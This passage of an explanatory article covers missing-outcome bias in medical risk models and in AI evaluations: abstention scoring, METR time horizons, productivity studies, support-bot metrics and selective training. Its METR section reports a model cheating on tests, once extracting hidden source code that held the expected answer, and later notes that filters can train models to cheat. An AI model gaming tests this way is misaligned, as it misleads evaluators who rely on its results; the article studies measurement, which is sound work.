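The penalty lowers the estimated risk for untested patients, and lowers it more for those whom doctors would usually test. Suppose two untested patients both have an estimated risk of 40%, and their chances of being tested were 80% and 20%. If the model could fit each patient separately, one round would lower their estimated risks to about 31% and 38%, so the patient from the under-tested group would now rank above the other. Further rounds would keep lowering both estimates. The method relies on tested patients to prevent this, because the same model also has to fit their results.

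The correction assumes that a patient's group affects testing but has no effect on disease beyond the recorded features. If one group is at higher risk for unrecorded reasons, the method may attribute part of that difference to testing. It also can't learn anything about patients who have no chance of being tested.

Chang and Wiens tried the method on simulated patients, a quarter of whom had a test. Its median AUC was 0.787, better than the 0.657 from treating untested patients as healthy but below the 0.815 from training only on tested patients. However, it was more dependable across different simulated patterns of disease, with a lowest AUC of 0.768, compared with 0.623 for training only on tested patients.

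A second test used records of 5,301 patients to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. About 90% of the patients had a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as the truth and hid some of them using simulated testing rules. The method's median AUC was 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the next best method and 0.633 for a model trained on every diagnosis. The method recovered most of the performance lost by hiding diagnoses, but even the model trained on all of them was weak.

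### Using a known disease rate

Outside statistics can narrow the range of possible missing outcomes. Suppose doctors test 200 of 1,000 patients and find 60 with a disease. From these records alone, anywhere from none to all of the other 800 could have it. If a disease register shows that 10% of such patients are ill, there should be about 40 cases among the 800, or 5%. If the rate is known only to be between 8% and 12%, there should be 20 to 60 cases.

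*Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data is Missing* (Garg, Balachandar and Pierson) models both testing and disease, allowing for unrecorded features that affect both. Its "prevalence constraint" uses the disease rate to fix the number of missing cases. The rate doesn't identify which patients those are, so the paper adds an "expertise constraint", which assumes that doctors mostly test according to risk and that only a limited set of known features can make them deviate from this.

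The researchers prove that these constraints never make the model's estimates less precise and can make them more precise. But the estimates can still be wrong if a constraint is false, for instance if the register covers a different population or doctors have a bias that the model doesn't allow for.

When applied to breast cancer testing, the model used seven health, demographic and genetic features. Without the constraints, it learned an implausible relationship between age and cancer risk, and the prevalence constraint made the results more plausible. The model's risk estimates predicted cancer diagnoses among both tested and untested patients, and suggested that doctors had underused genetic information.

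Garg and colleagues leave open which constraints would suit other fields. Registers or surveys measure how common many diseases are, but a lender has no such source for the default rate among all its applicants. Monedo could estimate that rate, 66%, only because it had approved loans at random.

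## Where does the problem appear in language models and AI agents?

Fewer outcomes are impossible to observe with language models than in lending or medicine. A lender can't learn how a refused applicant would have repaid, but a developer can usually make a model answer any question and then check the answer. The metrics still depend on the denominator, because developers and evaluators decide whether to count questions the model declined, test runs in which it cheated, and tasks that nobody gave it.

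### Accuracy on attempted questions

SimpleQA is OpenAI's set of factual questions that each have one right answer. OpenAI sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an OpenAI paper, gives results for two of its small models. The last row of the table shows each model's right answers divided by the number of questions it attempted.

| | o4-mini (older) | gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) |
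|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Not attempted | 1% | 52% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 24% | 46% |

The newer model's accuracy on attempted questions is nearly double the older model's, while its accuracy on all questions is two points lower. The biggest difference is that the newer model gives about a third as many wrong answers, which neither accuracy figure shows.

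These results don't show which model would be more accurate if both had answered every question. The older one would have got 24% to 25% right, and the newer one anywhere from 22% to 74%. An evaluator can find out by rerunning the test and requiring an answer to every question.

Which model is better depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer scores 1, no answer scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*k*. The older model then averages 0.24 − 0.75*k* and the newer one 0.22 − 0.26*k*. The newer model scores higher when *k* is above about 0.04, meaning a wrong answer does more than about 4% as much harm as a right answer does good. If *k* is 1, the averages are −0.51 and −0.04, so a model that refused every question would score higher than either.

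OpenAI argues that most benchmarks encourage guessing because they rank models by accuracy on all questions, which scores a wrong answer the same as no answer. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday, naming a random date gives it a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while admitting ignorance gives it none. Accuracy therefore rewards guessing even though it counts the whole population, because of how it scores wrong answers and abstentions. OpenAI has an interest in this argument, since its newer model looks worse on accuracy alone, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

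The company proposes penalising confident errors more than abstentions and giving partial credit for suitable expressions of uncertainty. With a penalty of *k*, a model with a chance *p* of being right gains by answering only if *p* is above *k* / (1 + *k*). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. The benchmark should give the model the penalty, since the model can't calculate the threshold without it.

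A model can have a high abstention rate without being weak. When OpenAI introduced SimpleQA, it found that o1-mini and o1-preview, which spend longer reasoning, declined more questions than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o. OpenAI suggested that reasoning may help a model identify questions it can't answer.

OpenAI reports that some models now get nearly 100% on SimpleQA, and for them the two denominators give almost the same result. But in ordinary use, some questions are ambiguous or depend on information that isn't available. A benchmark that includes such questions should count declining to answer or asking for clarification as a success. Otherwise even a perfect model would lose marks, and a developer could raise its score only by making it guess.

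### Test runs that an evaluator leaves out

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks in many steps using software tools, can also cheat on a test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has to decide how to count those attempts when it measures a model's "50% time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled people attempt most of the tasks. The geometric mean of their successful completion times becomes the length of the task.
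2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model works on them.

In June, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

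| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

For example, suppose a model attempts 60 long tasks. It succeeds honestly in 12, fails honestly in 18 and cheats in 30. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator drops those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The 20% and 70% serve as worst-case bounds on the model's success rate without cheating. The 40% is right only if the model would have succeeded as often in the dropped runs as it did in the honest ones. It is too high if the model cheated mainly when it couldn't find a real solution.

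An employer who wants the work done should count a cheating run as a failure, because the task remains undone. But a model that cheats may also be able to do the task properly, so 11.3 hours could be too low for assessing whether a model is dangerous.

Leaving out the runs also removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the range reaches 11,400 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder. Without results for long tasks, the 50% point depends heavily on the slope of the curve at shorter lengths.

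Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks, and the natural logarithm of its odds of success falls by a fixed amount each time the task length doubles. If that amount is 0.5, its success rate is 92% on one-hour tasks and falls to 50% at about 27 hours. If the amount is 0.25, the rate is 87% on one-hour tasks and falls to 50% at about 187 hours. A five-point difference on one-hour tasks therefore corresponds to a roughly sevenfold difference in the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

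METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on METR catching the cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to find suspicious runs, and any run whose cheating they miss counts as a success.

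The human times are also subject to selection, because they include only successful attempts. Suppose four people attempt a task. Two finish, in 4 and 9 hours, and the others give up. The geometric mean of the successful times is 6 hours, which leaves out the people who found the task hardest and would make hard tasks look shorter than they are. But METR thinks its times are probably too long overall, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day.

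Modelling assumptions matter more as models become too capable for the test to measure well. In a March post on these assumptions, METR (2026) explained that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered its time-horizon estimates by up to 20% for recent models and by less for earlier ones.

### Tasks that developers kept out of a study

METR also studies whether AI tools make software developers faster. In its first experiment, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. A second experiment began that August, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Developers described each task they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

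Random assignment makes the two groups of tasks comparable even if the submitted tasks are unrepresentative. In an update on the second experiment, METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. Other developers declined to join the study, so it probably missed some of the people who expected the most from AI.

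Withholding even a few tasks can greatly change the saving a study measures. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks, and AI cuts the time per task from 10 hours to 9 for 90 of them and from 20 hours to 2 for the other 10. If the developer submits only the 90, the study measures a saving of 10%. Across all 100 tasks, AI cuts the total from 1,100 hours to 830, a saving of about 25%.

In METR's raw results, developers who had also taken part in the first experiment took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these estimates a likely lower bound on the true speedup, and only very weak evidence of its size.

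The case for a lower bound depends on developers knowing which tasks AI would speed up. They may judge this poorly, since METR found earlier that self-reported speedups can be quite unreliable. If AI would have helped no more than usual on the tasks they withheld, withholding them biased the result less than the developers think.

Some tasks also dropped out after random assignment. Developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. Such losses can make the two groups of tasks different, as when patients leave a drug trial. If developers abandon the longest tasks assigned without AI, the average time in that group falls and AI looks less useful.

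METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the selection bias. The measurements had other problems. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long a task took, and some reported that the quality of their work differed with and without AI.

An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speedup of about 20% after adjusting for missing tasks and developers. The adjustment used values chosen to lean towards a high speedup, so the result shows how much selection might matter and isn't a best guess.

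METR is considering several new study designs. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing which tasks enter the study, but those tasks might differ from their normal work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing would reduce this selection, but even more developers might refuse to take part. Short experiments with higher pay could persuade more developers to stay.

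### Tasks that a computer can mark

Most of the tasks behind METR's time horizons come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR designed them to be self-contained, with results that a program can check. This makes testing practical but leaves out work where success is hard to define. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the agents' work as a whole than when a program checks it.

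*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's newer evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A suite limited to automatic marking would have missed both results, though two tests can't show how models do on judgement in general.

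The commentator Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a selection bias towards clear-cut tasks in AI benchmarks. He compares benchmark-based estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He finds that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

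Part of that gap comes from how the sources measure task length. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. Dividing by ten still leaves a three- to fourfold gap, but that figure depends on rough conversions. The tasks at OpenAI and Google are also a selected sample, because staff chose what to give the models.

### Success on the work people delegate

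OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

These gains could come from better agents, from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, or from both. In OpenAI's breakdown, agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run finished models. If researchers went from delegating equal numbers of each to delegating three monitoring tasks for every inference and serving task, the overall success rate would rise from 52% to about 66% with no change in the agents. OpenAI could separate the two effects by having agents attempt a random sample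 of all research tasks each month.

Naam adjusts OpenAI's figures upwards to account for delegated tasks that may have been ambiguous or impossible, and for errors in the agents' tools. Suppose agents complete 46 of 100 tasks and nobody could have completed 10 of the others. Their success rate on the possible tasks is 46 out of 90, or 51%. This rate is a fair measure of the agents, provided that whoever decides which tasks are impossible doesn't know which ones the agents failed. A researcher planning next week's work still needs the 46% rate, because some of that work will be impossible too.

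### Ratings and resolution rates

Labels for customer-facing assistants are less reliable because many operators learn about quality from optional user ratings. Version 2 of the help service answered 600 requests, 540 of them correctly. Suppose that users who leave a rating always rate right answers positively and wrong answers negatively.

| Who tends to leave a rating | Positive ratings | Negative ratings | Share positive |
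|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of users with right answers, 30% with wrong ones | 54 | 18 | 75% |
| 20% of users with right answers, 5% with wrong ones | 108 | 3 | 97% |

The true figure is 90% in both cases. An operator who saw only the 72 ratings in the top row and assumed nothing about the other users could conclude only that between 9% and 97% of the answers were right. Staff could estimate the true figure to within about 6 points by checking 100 answers drawn at random.

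Monthly changes in ratings are also hard to interpret. If the service starts asking for ratings in a more prominent place, satisfied users who used to ignore the request may begin to respond. The average rating then rises even though the model's answers are no better.

Operators may instead report a resolution rate, the share of conversations in which the assistant solved the problem. This rate depends on what counts as solved and which conversations are in the denominator. Suppose version 2 answers 600 requests. Afterward, 200 users confirm that their problem is solved, 40 ask for a person, and 360 stop replying. Staff later find that all 40 users who asked for a person had received a wrong answer, as had 20 of those who stopped replying.

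| Definition of the resolution rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| User confirmed or stopped replying, among conversations with no request for a person | 560 / 560 | 100% |
| User confirmed or stopped replying, among answered requests | 560 / 600 | 93% |
| Staff judged the answer right, among answered requests | 540 / 600 | 90% |
| Staff judged the answer right, among all requests | 540 / 1,000 | 54% |
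| User confirmed, among all requests | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |

The rate is 100% by definition, because the calculation removes everyone who asked for help and counts those who said nothing as successes. A company comparing two suppliers' assistants should ask each supplier for the counts behind its rate, including the requests that never reached the assistant. It can then apply the same definition to both, using the procedure for population metrics described earlier.

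The 54% leaves out the fallback, so it shows how much work the assistant takes off staff but not how many customers got help in the end.

### Training on successful attempts

Developers also choose which of a model's attempts to train on. In one method, the model tries each problem several times, and developers fine-tune it (train it further) on the attempts that pass a check. This method doesn't require people to write solutions, but it gives hard problems less influence on the training.

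Suppose a developer has 100 easy problems, which the model solves 90% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which it solves 10% of the time. If the model attempts each problem four times and the developer trains on the correct solutions, the developer would expect to keep 360 solutions to easy problems and 40 to hard ones. Hard problems make up half of the original set but only a tenth of the training data. About 66 of the hard problems would have no correct solution and would be missing from the training data.

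Keeping at most one solution per problem would raise the hard problems' share of the training data to about 25%. If the developer also made 16 attempts at each hard problem, about 81 of the hard problems would have a solution, and their share would be about 45%. Extra attempts don't help with problems the model can't solve at all, so the developer needs a solution from a person or a stronger model, or an easier version of the problem that the model can learn from first.

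Training a model only on attempts that pass a check can also teach it the wrong behavior. The check may pass attempts that cheat, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's use of hidden source code, and the developer would then be training the model to cheat. If the filter keeps only correct answers, it also discards every attempt in which the model admitted that it didn't know. OpenAI says a related problem arises in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The model sees examples of fluent language but none marked as false, which makes it harder to learn the difference between valid and invalid statements.

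This resembles selective labels in that the model learns from a filtered set of cases and may do worse on those the filter removes. But the developer, unlike a lender, knows how the rejected cases turned out. It can calculate the success rate over all 200 problems, which is 50% here, and see that the model does badly on the hard ones. It doesn't know what a correct solution to the rejected problems would look like, but it can try again as often as its budget allows without putting a borrower or patient at risk.

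### Problems that no attempt solves

Reinforcement learning can use failed attempts as well as successful ones. The model tries a problem, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, describe how this works in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method for training reasoning models. For each attempt in a group, it calculates

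advantage = (score − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores + a small constant)

and uses the result to decide how strongly to encourage or discourage that attempt.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. With scores of 1 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The developer then uses computation on eight attempts, but comparing them provides no training signal. Wang and colleagues report that a substantial fraction of training problems fall into one of these two cases.

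A rarely solved problem therefore contributes only occasionally. If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that *G* independent attempts include both a success and a failure is 1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*:

| Chance of solving the problem | Chance of a learning signal, 8 attempts | Chance of a learning signal, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
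| 1% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% |

In METR's tests, an agent running GPT-5 attempted tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a developer had used those tasks for training with GRPO, only the ones with mixed results would have provided a signal. But practice on one task can help with another, so a task that the agent always fails at first may produce mixed results later in training.

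A developer that drops uninformative problems from training should still include them in its metrics. Suppose a model always solves 300 of 1,000 problems, never solves 400, and solves the other 300 half the time. The developer trains only on that last group until the model solves those problems 80% of the time. The success rate in training rises from 50% to 80%, but the rate over all 1,000 problems rises only from 45% to 54%, and the model still solves none of the 400 hardest.

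### A filter that decides which problems to try

To avoid wasted attempts, Wang and colleagues propose using a model that needs little compute to predict how useful each problem will be. A model that needs more compute attempts only the problems whose predicted usefulness is above a threshold, and the results update the predictor. If the predictions are perfect and every attempt takes the same compute, the fraction of attempts still needed equals the fraction of problems that are useful, so a developer with one useful problem in five needs only a fifth as many attempts.

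This design also produces selective labels, because the cheap model gets no results for the problems it rejects. A wrong rejection can therefore go uncorrected, as happened with the help service's refund questions. The expensive model also keeps changing, so a correct rejection can become wrong once that model can solve the problem.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't replace exploration when the predictions are uncertain, and that exploration reduces the saving. Their broader claim, that the share of useful attempts helps explain how efficiently AI systems improve with scale, is a hypothesis.

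Exploring some of the rejected problems would take little extra compute. Suppose the filter admits 2,000 of 10,000 problems. Trying a random 1% of the other 8,000 would add 80 problems, which would increase compute by about 4% if every problem took the same amount. If 8 of the 80 gave mixed results, the developer could estimate that the filter was wrongly rejecting roughly 800 useful problems, with a 95% margin of about 500 either way.
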